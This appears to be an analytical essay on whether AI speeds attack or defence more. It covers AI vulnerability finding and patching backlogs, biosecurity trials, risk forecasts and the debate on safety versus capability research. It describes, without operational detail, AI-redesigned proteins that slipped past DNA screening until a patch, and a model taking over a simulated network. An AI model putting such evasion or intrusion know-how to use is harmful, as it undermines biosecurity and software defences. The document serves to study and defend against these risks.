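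These totals depend on how hard people search as well as on how good their tools are, which makes Claude Mythos Preview difficult to judge. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations in April 2026 so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) looked at 21 organisations and found that their serious flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Glasswing also included up to $100 million in usage credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

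The gain in exploiting flaws is much clearer. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend on an index that combines about fifteen benchmarks, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Some evidence that seems to be about finding flaws is also about exploiting them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) cites CyberGym, a benchmark on which models went from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85%. CyberGym gives a model a description of a flaw, and the model has to write code that triggers the flaw.

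Skill at exploiting flaws also helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. The security company Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner, estimated that the newest models did a year's worth of penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) in under three weeks. That would be at least a seventeenfold speed-up, but only for the first stage, finding flaws.

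### From a report to a fix

Someone has to confirm every suspected flaw. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of those Claude finds in open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. By 2 November, Claude had found 37,966 suspected flaws. Outside security firms had checked about a sixth of them and confirmed 94% of those they checked. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, and maintainers had released patches for 629 of the flaws. The company says that human review is the step that limits the pace, and that it has yet to report many flaws it knows to be real.

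Critics usually cite a lower number of fixes than 629. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that the company had reported to maintainers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 217 are ledger entries with the status "fixed", whereas the 629 include every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a patch, even if the maintainer never answered the report. Neither number covers what partners such as Microsoft repaired in their own products. The higher number is the better measure, but even by that count, seven in eight reported flaws have no known patch.

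The backlog is also growing. Between late May and early November, Anthropic reported about 3,500 more flaws and maintainers patched about 530. Many of the other patches may still be in progress. But with nearly seven flaws reported for every one patched, maintainers look much like the overloaded single team of responders.

In October Anthropic began offering to send maintainers its findings without checking them first, which shifts the review to the maintainers but doesn't shorten it. Curl's maintainer rejected 19 of 34 reports and confirmed six as minor flaws, with nine still to assess, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, and curl has been searched for flaws unusually thoroughly, so a larger share of reports to other projects may be valid. Cornelißen, who runs a small AI-assisted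 search, checked each of 120 findings before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. That is a small sample from an interested party, but it suggests that maintainers can act quickly on reports they trust.

Writing the patch is probably no longer the slow part of fixing a flaw. In August 2025, at the final of a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, taking 45 minutes per patch on average. Maintainers still have to check that a patch removes the cause of the flaw and breaks nothing else. Owners who control both the code and the machines it runs on can move faster. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), though "issues" may include many things other than flaws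 in code.

It is getting harder to keep a flaw secret until the patch is ready. Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in early September to more than 1,600 in early November. If several defenders can find the same flaw independently, an attacker presumably can too. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) therefore cuts the time before the company publishes a serious flaw from 90 days to 30, for reports from January 2027 onwards. The deadline puts pressure on maintainers, but if they miss it, the flaw will be public before there is a patch. Anthropic will negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, including critical infrastructure.

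### From a released patch to a safe machine

A patch doesn't protect a machine until the owner installs it, and in the meantime it shows attackers where the flaw was. They can compare the old code with the new, and AI speeds this up. Google's researchers think that attackers may find this easier than looking for unknown flaws. Greig describes a case in which an AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of publication, and five more groups within seven. If defenders find flaws faster but owners don't install patches faster, attackers can end up with more flaws to exploit.

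Organisations take months to install patches. The credit-rating company Moody's found that the median time to patch was 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to exploit and 107 days for other flaws, as Poireault reported. The data are from February 2026, before Mythos Preview. The table instead compares exploitation figures from *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) with patching figures from Verizon's study of more than 13,000 organisations, as reported by CyberScoop. The patching figures cover flaws that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists as exploited.

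| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Exploited flaws that attackers used by the day of publication | 29% (2025) | 23% (first half of 2026) |
| Median time to patch a listed flaw fully | 32 days (2024) | 43 days (2025) |
| Listed flaws that organisations patched fully | 38% (2024) | 26% (2025) |

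On these figures, exploitation became 1.5 times as fast, while patching took a third longer. However, the periods do not match, and exploitation may have sped up less than it appears. When more new flaws appear, the flaws that attackers use will be younger on average even if attackers work no faster. In the first half of 2026, about 200 flaws were known to have been exploited within a month of publication, much as in earlier years. Over the longer record, *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) reports an even greater delay, with a median of 272 days for 1,656 flaws in CISA's catalogue and more than a year for 47% of them.

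Patching slowed even though organisations fixed more flaws. They fixed about 30% more instances of known flaws in 2025 than in 2024, but the number of instances rose from 296 million to 527 million, according to Security Point Break (2026), so the share they fixed fell from roughly 17% to 12%. Organisations have to test each patch with their other software and schedule restarts, and some old devices no longer receive patches. CISA now recommends patching the most dangerous flaws within three days, which would require most organisations to work more than ten times as fast as they do now.

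### How many flaws attackers use

VulnCheck's figure of 1.4% is the number of flaws newly known to be exploited in the first half of 2026, whatever their age, divided by the number published in that period. It is not the chance that attackers will exploit a new flaw, since they may still exploit many of those published in that period. The ratio has fallen from 2.7% in late 2023, mainly because the number of published flaws has grown so fast. That number rose by 45% from the previous six months, while the number of flaws newly known to be exploited rose by 10% to 495.

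Attackers do not seem to prefer AI-found flaws to others. Of 1,061 that Garrity traced, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. Google's narrower count is more worrying, with 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 against 127 in all of 2025, a pace that would raise the annual total by two thirds. Both counts include only exploitation that somebody noticed.

Criminals have begun to use AI to find unknown flaws. The Next Web reported that Google discovered one such flaw before a criminal group could use it in a planned mass attack. But much of the AI-written exploit code that people post publicly is useless. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) found that fakes were common and that many supposed exploits contained no exploit code.

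### Which side gains more from the same tools

Defenders may have the advantage because they can search their own code before they release it, and a flaw they remove is gone for good. If a program contains a limited number of flaws that current models can find, a thorough search will eventually leave few for an attacker with a similar model to find. Curl may already be close to that point for Mythos Preview, though a stronger model might find flaws that Mythos Preview missed.

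Defenders can also remove code that outsiders can reach and users don't need, which gets rid of its undiscovered flaws along with the known ones. Anthropic used Claude to look for chances to do this in 25 open-source projects, and it flagged 493 issues (Constantin, 2026, *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*). The security researcher Halvar Flake called this approach "the one thing that reliably works".

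Attackers need only one way in, and they can choose the organisation that updates most slowly. Moody's expects AI to make smaller companies worth attacking because each attempt will cost less. The number of attempts would then grow with the attackers' computing power, and so would the hazard rate during the exposure gap.

Much depends on how long defenders have better models than attackers. Moody's cites an estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute that models anyone can download are four to seven months behind the best ones in hacking ability. If maintainers took the full 90 days to release a patch and owners took the median 87 days to install it, half of the installations would still be unpatched after nearly six months. A 30-day deadline would shorten that to just under four months, barely within the low end of the estimated lead. Any wait for a finding to be reviewed adds to these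 totals, and attackers will look for the slower half of owners. Early access to a strong model therefore helps defenders, but doesn't by itself ensure that systems are patched before attackers have a similar model.

### Proving that software has no flaws of a given kind

Formal verification could make many patches unnecessary. Engineers write a precise description of what a program should do, and then prove mathematically that the code always does it. Unlike testing, which covers only the inputs somebody tries, a proof covers every input. In 2009 a team in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. The proof took about twenty person-years. Commercial operating systems have tens of millions of lines, so engineers have mostly used the method for small, critical components.

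Formal verification is the protection that AI seems most likely to speed up as much as it speeds up attack. As elsewhere in mathematics, a computer can check the finished proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. If AI reduced the labour of writing a proof a hundredfold, the work on the seL4 kernel would fall from twenty person-years to about ten person-weeks. It is uncertain whether that reduction would carry over to large, untidy programs.

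People would still have to decide what the description should say, and a program can match a bad description perfectly. The proof also depends on assumptions about the hardware and doesn't protect against stolen passwords. Installation is again the largest obstacle, because a verified program protects only those who replace their old one. Verification might therefore make new software very safe within a few years while hospitals and waterworks kept running their current systems.

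### What would make a software failure catastrophic

Most break-ins cost money and expose private data. To approach Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation, an attack would have to disable essential services such as electricity, water and food distribution in many places at once. The outages would also have to outlast reserves, perhaps because the attack destroyed equipment or the backups needed for recovery. The most plausible way in would be a flaw in a component that many of these systems share.

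Exploitation statistics are a poor guide to the chance of such an attack, because they count a flaw in a website add-on the same as one in the controls of a power station. About a third of the flaws newly exploited in the first half of 2026 were in software for managing websites. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) found that exploitation is concentrated in a small group of high-impact flaws. The danger from that group could rise even while the average rate of exploitation kept falling.

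Tests of whole attacks are more relevant. Mythos Preview took over an entire simulated network called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. No other model had succeeded. But Quinn reported that the AI Security Institute, which ran the test, could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. Moody's found no publicly documented campaign by real attackers on the scale of what AI agents have done in developers' tests.

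The evidence on patching is more directly relevant to catastrophic risk, because owners of the systems whose failure would do the most harm often cannot install a patch within a month. Anthropic makes an exception for these systems for that reason. Finding flaws faster may protect them less than older precautions, such as keeping the controls off the internet and training staff to run the plant by hand.

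## Biology and materials: designing, making and defending

In software, attackers and defenders both do most of their work on computers. In biology, both also need a laboratory, where cells grow at the same speed for either side. They differ more after the laboratory work, because a vaccine maker must show that a product is safe and effective before doctors may use it, and an attacker faces no such requirement.

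| Stage | Engineered pathogen | Vaccine or drug | Mask or air filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Mostly computer work | Mostly computer work | Engineers settled most of it long ago |
| Synthesis | Skilled laboratory work, done in secret | Skilled laboratory work, with open hiring and supply | Little or none |
| Testing | No legal duty, but an untested agent may fail | Animal studies, human trials, official approval | Short bench tests |
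| Manufacture | Possibly a small amount, if it spreads | Millions or billions of doses | Millions of units |
| Distribution | Contagion, if it works | Clinics, cold storage, people's consent | Purchase, fitting, upkeep |

AI speeds up the step in the first row most, and the attacker's remaining steps take less time than the vaccine maker's. This is the main reason to fear that uneven acceleration in biology favours attackers.

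### Why trials take time

Doctors give vaccines to healthy people, so even a rare side effect matters. One that killed 1 in 10,000 would cause 100,000 deaths among a billion recipients, but only one or two in a trial that vaccinated 15,000 people. An attacker who doesn't care whom their product hurts has no reason to look for such effects.

Trials also have to wait for infections. Suppose researchers need 150 cases among unvaccinated volunteers to tell whether a vaccine works. If 15,000 volunteers are unvaccinated and 0.5% of them catch the disease each month, the trial takes two months once everyone is enrolled and the vaccine has had time to take effect. Doubling the number of volunteers would halve that time, but a better AI model would not. If trials and approval make up 60% of the time needed to develop a vaccine, and AI shortens only the rest, the overall speed-up is at most 1.67 times,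 by the bottleneck formula.

Governments can shorten the wait by approving a product provisionally in an emergency or by paying for factories before the results are in. Either way, they have to decide how much risk to accept, even if research gets faster.

An attacker who skips trials can't know whether the agent will work. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* points out that protein design software poses a risk only once somebody has produced the protein. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, cites a 2014 book in which Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the main obstacle to biological weapons has been the difficulty of the research, more than access to materials. Few people have the skills, and most of those who do don't want to kill anyone. A terrorist group also has to recruit them in secret, while a vaccine company can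 advertise.

The danger therefore depends heavily on whether AI can replace scarce laboratory skill.

### Whether AI makes novices competent

AI clearly helps with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices using language models with novices who had only the internet. Access to the models raised the odds of a correct answer about fourfold, with accuracy rising from roughly 5% to over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems that come up in virology experiments, the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

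The best evidence on laboratory work is much less dramatic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site ran between June and August 2025. The trial gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. One randomly chosen group could use the leading models of the time, with their safety filters off, and the other could use only the internet. Participants were trained only in safety and how to use a language model. They worked alone on five tasks, such as growing cells and producing a harmless virus, that together resemble a standard procedure in virology. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

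Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

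The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give novices the skills of a virologist, but it does little to show that the models made no difference, because so few people finished in either group. With so few successes, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, which might have mattered if the trial had lasted longer.

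The advantage was much smaller at the bench than on the computer, partly because the models often suggested wrong materials and novices have trouble noticing such errors. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for skills that people learn by watching.

Real novices would find the work harder than the trial's participants did, because the participants did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain supplies, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project. But the models tested are now more than a year out of date, and newer ones may help more. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, describes the stricter safeguards that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic applied them because of evidence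 that the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons. Nobody has published a laboratory trial of comparable size with the models of late 2026, and such a trial would be more useful than another written test.

Robots could eventually remove the need for manual laboratory skill. AI can already write instructions for liquid-handling machines, but NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* notes that laboratory robots are not yet widespread and that even advanced laboratories usually need human help. The shortage of robots slows defenders as well as attackers, though defenders will probably get them first because they can buy them openly.

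### Screening DNA orders

Many biologists order DNA from companies that make it. The companies can screen each order, usually by comparing it with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. If the closest match is a sequence of concern, a person reviews the order. Screening can therefore stop an attacker from turning a design on a computer into physical DNA.

In 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to worry that AI could be used to get around nucleic acid screening. Protein design software can rewrite a protein's sequence so that it looks unfamiliar while the protein keeps its shape. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested this on computers in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They redesigned proteins of concern with freely available software and found that existing screening tools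 could not reliably detect the new versions.

The team worked quietly with screening companies and DNA makers on a repair before publishing. According to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, the work took ten months and ended with a patch that went to DNA companies around the world. An earlier account of the project, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, reports that after the patches, screening detected an average of 97% of the redesigned proteins that computer measures rated as more likely to work.

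Nobody in the study made the redesigned proteins, so it could not show how many would have worked. A later laboratory study, *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, tried the same approach on harmless proteins. Its results suggest that current design tools may not be good enough to make a protein that both works and looks different enough to get past the patched screening. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, then gave four patched tools a harder test. Two performed well without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too much and the other raised too many false alarms, but upgraded versions of both did better.

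This is the most encouraging case in biology so far, because defenders found and repaired the weakness before anyone is known to have used it. Ten months is slow by software security standards, but this patch had to reach only the companies that make DNA.

Protection is still incomplete, because a good screening tool does not help if a company does not use it or ignores its warnings. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* describes companies as differing in both their screening tools and what they do with suspicious orders. Software could fix the differences in tools within months, but how companies handle suspicious orders depends on staff, incentives and law.

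Wittmann and colleagues expect the present method to become less effective as design tools improve, because it looks for resemblance to known threats, and a good enough tool could produce a threat that resembles none of them. The alternative is to predict what a sequence does. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues for moving towards this approach, but as of July 2026 no such system was ready for use. The research behind it overlaps with protein design research, because both depend on understanding how a sequence gives a protein its function. Dangerous and protective capabilities might therefore speed up by similar factors here, which is rare in biology. Some orders may still contain too little information for any prediction, and the company then has to judge the customer.

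### Other protections, fast and slow

Systems that detect new outbreaks by sequencing can also be updated quickly. Laboratories can sequence the genetic material in wastewater or patient samples, and software can search the results for a new pathogen on the day its sequence is published. Setting up the sampling network takes longer, and better software doesn't help a city that has no sampling sites.

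Vaccines and drugs are slow for the reasons already given. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome appearing in January 2020, but regulators did not authorise any vaccine tested in large trials until December, and even that was exceptionally fast.

AI does help with the design. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that during the pandemic, researchers used protein language models, which train on protein sequences much as chatbots train on text, to predict which variants would escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) reports that scientists have also used AI to design viruses that attack drug-resistant bacteria, and warns that such tools could be misused. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in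 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. This count shows how active the field is, but not how many more treatments reach patients or how much sooner they arrive.

Much of the slow work could happen before the danger appears. Companies can test and stockpile a drug that works against a whole family of viruses. They can also run early safety trials of a vaccine for a likely relative of the next pathogen, leaving less to do in an emergency. If AI made drugs and vaccines cheap to design, governments could afford to prepare for many more possible pathogens, provided they also paid for the trials.

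Masks, air filters and germicidal light (ultraviolet light that disables microbes in the air) work against airborne pathogens, natural or engineered, even if nobody has identified them, and they need no trial for each new threat. Their limits are manufacture and installation. If owners fitted better filters only when they replaced a building's ventilation system, once every twenty years, a quarter of buildings would have them after five years, however good the filters were. A subsidy that persuaded owners to replace their systems early would raise that share more than an AI system that invented a filter twice as effective. Germicidal light faces an additional delay, because some kinds can hurt eyes and skin, and regulators may want evidence about long exposure before people install it in schools.

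AI affects these protections least, and once they are in place, the speed of the danger also affects them least. But if a danger arrives ten years early, buildings whose owners planned to act in year eight will still be unprotected.

### Materials research

Better filters, sensors and batteries all depend on materials. A filter that let air through more easily would need less fan power and could work in older ventilation systems. A cheap sensor that detected pathogens in the air could warn people before anyone fell ill. Batteries could keep hospitals and water pumps running if an attack cut the electricity supply.

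Advances in materials can also create dangers, sometimes through the same products that bring benefits. A lighter battery lets an attack drone fly further. Stronger or more easily printed materials could make weapons cheaper to produce, which matters most if groups that could not afford a weapon before now can. A new catalyst can likewise make a chemical process cheaper. In 1909 Fritz Haber demonstrated a way to make ammonia from air, and by 1913 the German company BASF had a working plant. The plant made fertiliser, and during the First World War the same chemistry was used to make explosives.

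AI might also find new ways to make controlled substances, such as illegal drugs or toxic chemicals. Governments restrict many of these partly by monitoring sales of listed ingredients, so a method that starts from unlisted ones would weaken that control. Drug producers have been switching ingredients for decades without AI. Regulators can respond by adding the new ingredients to the list, which takes little research but a good deal of procedure. As with pathogens, using a new method still requires someone able to carry it out, in this case a chemist.

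No evidence yet shows whether new materials would create dangers or protections first. Even the speed-up in materials research is poorly established, and nobody has traced an AI-discovered material to a weapon or a widely used protection.

We can compare attackers and defenders in materials only by looking at the stages of development. Both have to manufacture the material, and neither product spreads by itself. Manufacture can take years, and lithium-ion batteries first went on sale in 1991, eleven years after the discovery of their key electrode material. Attackers have some advantage in testing, because a weapons maker may accept parts that sometimes fail, while a hospital wants certified equipment. This advantage is much smaller than in biology, and a state with large factories would benefit far more than a lone attacker.

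### How much AI changes the forecasts

Large biological attacks are rare, so estimates of how AI changes the risk rely on judgement. In the largest survey of this kind, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

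Most participants expected that to happen only after 2030. The institute and the research group SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had matched such a team by April 2025. Taken literally, the condition for the higher forecast was met before the forecast was published. But the laboratory trial suggests caution about accepting that forecast, since a high score on a written test did not lead to much success in practical work.

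In another scenario, AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus, and the experts' median estimate of the annual risk rose to 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their models closed and protected against misuse, and major economies required DNA companies to screen customers and orders. If these annual rates stayed constant for ten years, the cumulative probabilities would be about 12% and 4%. Governments could require both protections fairly quickly, and if the experts are right, this would remove most of the added risk without a new vaccine. However, keeping future models closed would not restrict models whose weights anyone can already download.

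*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* bases a similar estimate on historical cases and expert judgement. If AI increased the share of science graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points and also helped them plan attacks, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The report equates this increase to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. Those figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, far below Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation.

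Forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the others to finish the core tasks in the Active Site trial, but the trial did not find a rise of even ten percentage points. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters judged that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. They evidently think that laboratory skill is only one of several things that hold attackers back. They agreed more closely after seeing the trial's results and one another's estimates, so further trials could probably settle part of the dispute.

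### Clancy's model of faster science

Clancy examines whether it is good to speed up science, given that it saves lives every year but may also bring engineered pandemics closer. His model compares a world in which science continues as usual with one in which it stops for a year. He assumes that around 2038 small groups become able to make new and deadlier viruses, which begins a period he calls the time of perils. Pausing science delays this period by a year, but also delays a year's worth of gains in income and health.

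A simple version shows the logic. Imagine parents whose child will be born just as the time of perils begins. A year of science exposes the child to one extra year of danger, with a probability d of dying. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the expected cost is 2d lifetimes. The benefits arrive slowly and reach only the grandchild, whose lifetime well-being rises by about 0.125% through higher income and 0.261% through better health. Science is worth having if

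2d < 0.125% + 0.261%,

so the break-even danger is about 0.2% a year.

In the full model, Clancy estimates that a discovery takes 20 years to become a technology in rich countries and another 54 years to reach the average person in the world. A pandemic could cross the world in weeks or months. The model already includes this one kind of unevenness, in distribution, and its results are still favourable to science.

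Clancy bases his estimate of the danger on a 2022 forecasting tournament in which superforecasters (generalists with good records on short-term questions) debated with specialists, only 14 of whom worked on biosecurity. The superforecasters' median estimate was a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The biosecurity experts' median was about 10%. Clancy converts these and related answers into the yearly risks in the table, which uses his more realistic model of health. The return is how much good a dollar does when spent on science, compared with giving it to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

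| Forecast | Added yearly risk of death | Return on science | Added yearly risk of extinction | Value of the future above which a pause is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time of perils | 0 | 69 | 0 | – |
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 68 | 1 in 625,000 | about 19,000 years |
| Biosecurity experts | 0.0385% | 48 | 1 in 4,375 | about 95 years |

The return column excludes extinction. With extinction excluded, science is worthwhile under both forecasts, because the added risk of death would have to reach about 0.13% a year to cancel the benefits (0.15% in the simpler health model). That is more than three times the experts' figure and would mean somewhat more deaths every year than COVID-19 caused in 2021.

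Extinction changes the answer because it also destroys everything that would have come afterwards. The last column measures the value of that future in years of the whole world's present well-being. Under the experts' risk estimate, a pause is better if the future is worth more than about a century, and many people would accept that it is. Under the superforecasters' estimate, the future would have to be worth about 19,000 years.

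Clancy puts the odds at three to one that the superforecasters are right. He notes that participants who best predicted other people's answers estimated a lower risk of extinction. Those most worried about AI also gave much higher odds to disasters such as asteroid strikes, which suggests general pessimism. In an older survey, experts' middle estimates implied nearly three biological attacks between 2013 and 2022, but only one seems to have happened.

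These are reasonable grounds for discounting the experts, but they do little to support the lower number. One attack instead of three is weak evidence, and an absence of small attacks is almost no evidence about extinction. The tournament also predates ChatGPT. Since then, both experts and superforecasters have badly underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a written test. Clancy's inputs could therefore be out of date, even if his reasoning is sound.

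Clancy gives two further reasons for not slowing science. The discoveries that make the time of perils possible may already be public, with only AI needed to make them usable. In that case, pausing basic science would delay only the benefits. Faster science might also end the time of perils sooner, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. Researchers can change direction quickly when a threat is obvious, as they did during the pandemic, when roughly one new scientific paper in twenty was about COVID-19. Combining his probabilities, Clancy estimates about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the risk of extinction. He concedes that the losses in those cases could outweigh the gains in all the others, but he does not calculate this because he distrusts models so far from experience.

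An appendix adds a more general argument that faster technological progress favours defence. New technology is expensive at first, so large organisations get it T years before small groups. If most large organisations defend and only small groups attack, and technology grows at an annual rate g, the ratio of defensive to offensive capabilities is proportional to (1 + g)^T. With a ten-year lead, this factor is 1.2 at 2% growth and 6.2 at 20%.

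AI could weaken this advantage by giving small groups early access. If it gives them a fraction x of what only large organisations would otherwise have, the factor becomes

1 / [x + (1 − x)/(1 + g)^T].

If x is one half, the advantage can never exceed 2, however fast technology grows. The argument also depends on the lead staying the same length in years. If AI makes technology advance ten times as fast and also spread to small groups ten times as fast, the advantage does not change. The argument also does not cover governments that use new biology to attack.

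### If fields can speed up separately

In Clancy's main model, science is a single quantity, so the only choice is between more or less of all of it. But most of the benefits come from research unrelated to the danger, such as work on crops, cancer and computers.

Suppose one narrow field alone brings the time of perils closer but supplies only 5% of the benefits of science. If Clancy's figures are scaled roughly in proportion, an added risk of death of about 0.007% a year would cancel the field's benefits, compared with 0.13% for science as a whole. Speeding up the field would still be worthwhile on the superforecasters' forecast of 0.0021%. On the experts' forecast of 0.0385%, it would do far more harm than good, even with extinction left out. To break even, the field would have to supply more than a quarter of the benefits of science. The rest of science would be worth speeding up on either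 forecast, and so would research on screening or air filters.

The disagreement between forecasters therefore matters much more for a policy that can choose between fields than for one that can't. Clancy leans toward such a policy when he recommends that governments use separate policies to speed up science and to reduce risk, and he mentions experiments that make pathogens more dangerous as a case where the risk is unusually clear.

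Useful and harmful techniques may be hard to separate. In a 1955 essay that Clancy quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that they lie so close together that any separation would probably disappear within a decade. In protein design, for example, the same software can produce a medicine or disguise a toxin. Clancy replies that even a few years of separation could be valuable if AI may soon transform society. A few years would have been more than enough time for the ten-month repair of DNA screening, but not enough to refit most of the world's buildings with better filters.

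## Whether AI safety research is harder to speed up than capability research

Safety research and capability research have much more in common than attack and defense in biology, where only defenders have to run trials. The same company often does both kinds of AI research, with the same chips and AI assistants, so one might expect AI to speed them up about equally. The argument that capability research will gain more is older than these assistants and was originally about economic growth.

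### Insights that have to come in order

AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013) describes a race between friendly AI (FAI), a superintelligent system that reliably does what is good for people, and unfriendly AI, which does not. Yudkowsky expected friendly AI to need a mathematical theory of how a system can keep its goals while it rewrites itself, which would take a series of insights, each building on the one before. He thought developers of unfriendly AI could do without this theory. They could combine pieces that many teams worked on at the same time, and use computing power to make up for what they didn't understand.

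Extra researchers and computers would therefore help work on unfriendly AI more than work on friendly AI, and economic growth supplies both. Yudkowsky concluded that slower growth was probably good news, and said he would rather live in a world where unfriendly AI was due in 2055 than in 2035. He did not recommend trying to slow the economy.

In a comment below the post, Wei Dai gives an example of how growth can leave less time to correct course even if it helps both sides equally. Suppose that unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and friendly AI takes 2,000, and that each year researchers do 10 units of unfriendly work and 1 unit of friendly work. Without growth, unfriendly AI arrives after 100 years. If both efforts grow by 5% a year, it arrives after about 35. In either case, friendly AI has by then received about 100 units of work, a twentieth of what it needs. But with growth, people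 have about 65 fewer years to notice the problem and put more effort into safety.

Yudkowsky worried that growth also worsens the balance, because some of the safety work can't be sped up. His colleague Nate Soares later gave a numerical example in *A note about differential technological development* (Soares, 2022). Suppose making advanced AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of work. Any number of people can share 900 of them, in pieces of five years each. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, safety research can finish in time. A project that completes all 900 shareable person-years but brings dangerous AI forward by two years leaves only 24 years, one too few for the 25-year pieces. Soares uses the example to argue against researchers who justify work that advances capability by saying that it advances safety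 more.

The example assumes that capability research has no long sequence of steps of its own. One commenter asked Soares about this and suggested that a project might not make dangerous AI arrive any sooner if it only advanced the parts of capability research that can be shared among researchers. Capability research has some sequential steps, such as training runs of three months or more, but these are short compared with 25 years.

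Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thought Yudkowsky's argument depended on too many uncertain claims. It requires that future welfare depends mainly on the kind of AI people build, that they will build it soon, that success depends on a theory of stable goals, that the sequence of insights is the main obstacle to this theory, and that growth this year noticeably affects how researchers divide up the work. Christiano gave each claim at most even odds, and all of them together less than 1%. He also doubted that extra people do harm, since nobody would expect engineers to understand a dam less well before building it because more of them were working on it.

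Christiano's positive case for growth resembles Trammell and Aschenbrenner's. He argues that growth speeds up most of what people are trying to do, including education and better government, more than it speeds up accidents and wars. Yudkowsky replied that almost any prediction looks unlikely once someone splits it into enough steps. He said his own prediction depended mainly on whether safety or capability research is easier to divide among many researchers, and he put the odds that safety is harder to divide at between two and four to one.

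Christiano's objection is strong against the original claim, because an extra percentage point of growth has many effects and its effect on AI research is one of the more indirect. The objection is much weaker when AI speeds up AI research directly. But the sequential argument is also weaker in that case, because economic growth mostly adds researchers, whereas AI can also make each step faster. Soares suggests that a chain of insights may take decades because it needs a new generation of researchers, trained on a half-finished theory and young enough to see the problem in a new way. If AI systems can supply the insights, 25 years is no longer a natural minimum, because a new generation of models takes only months to develop.

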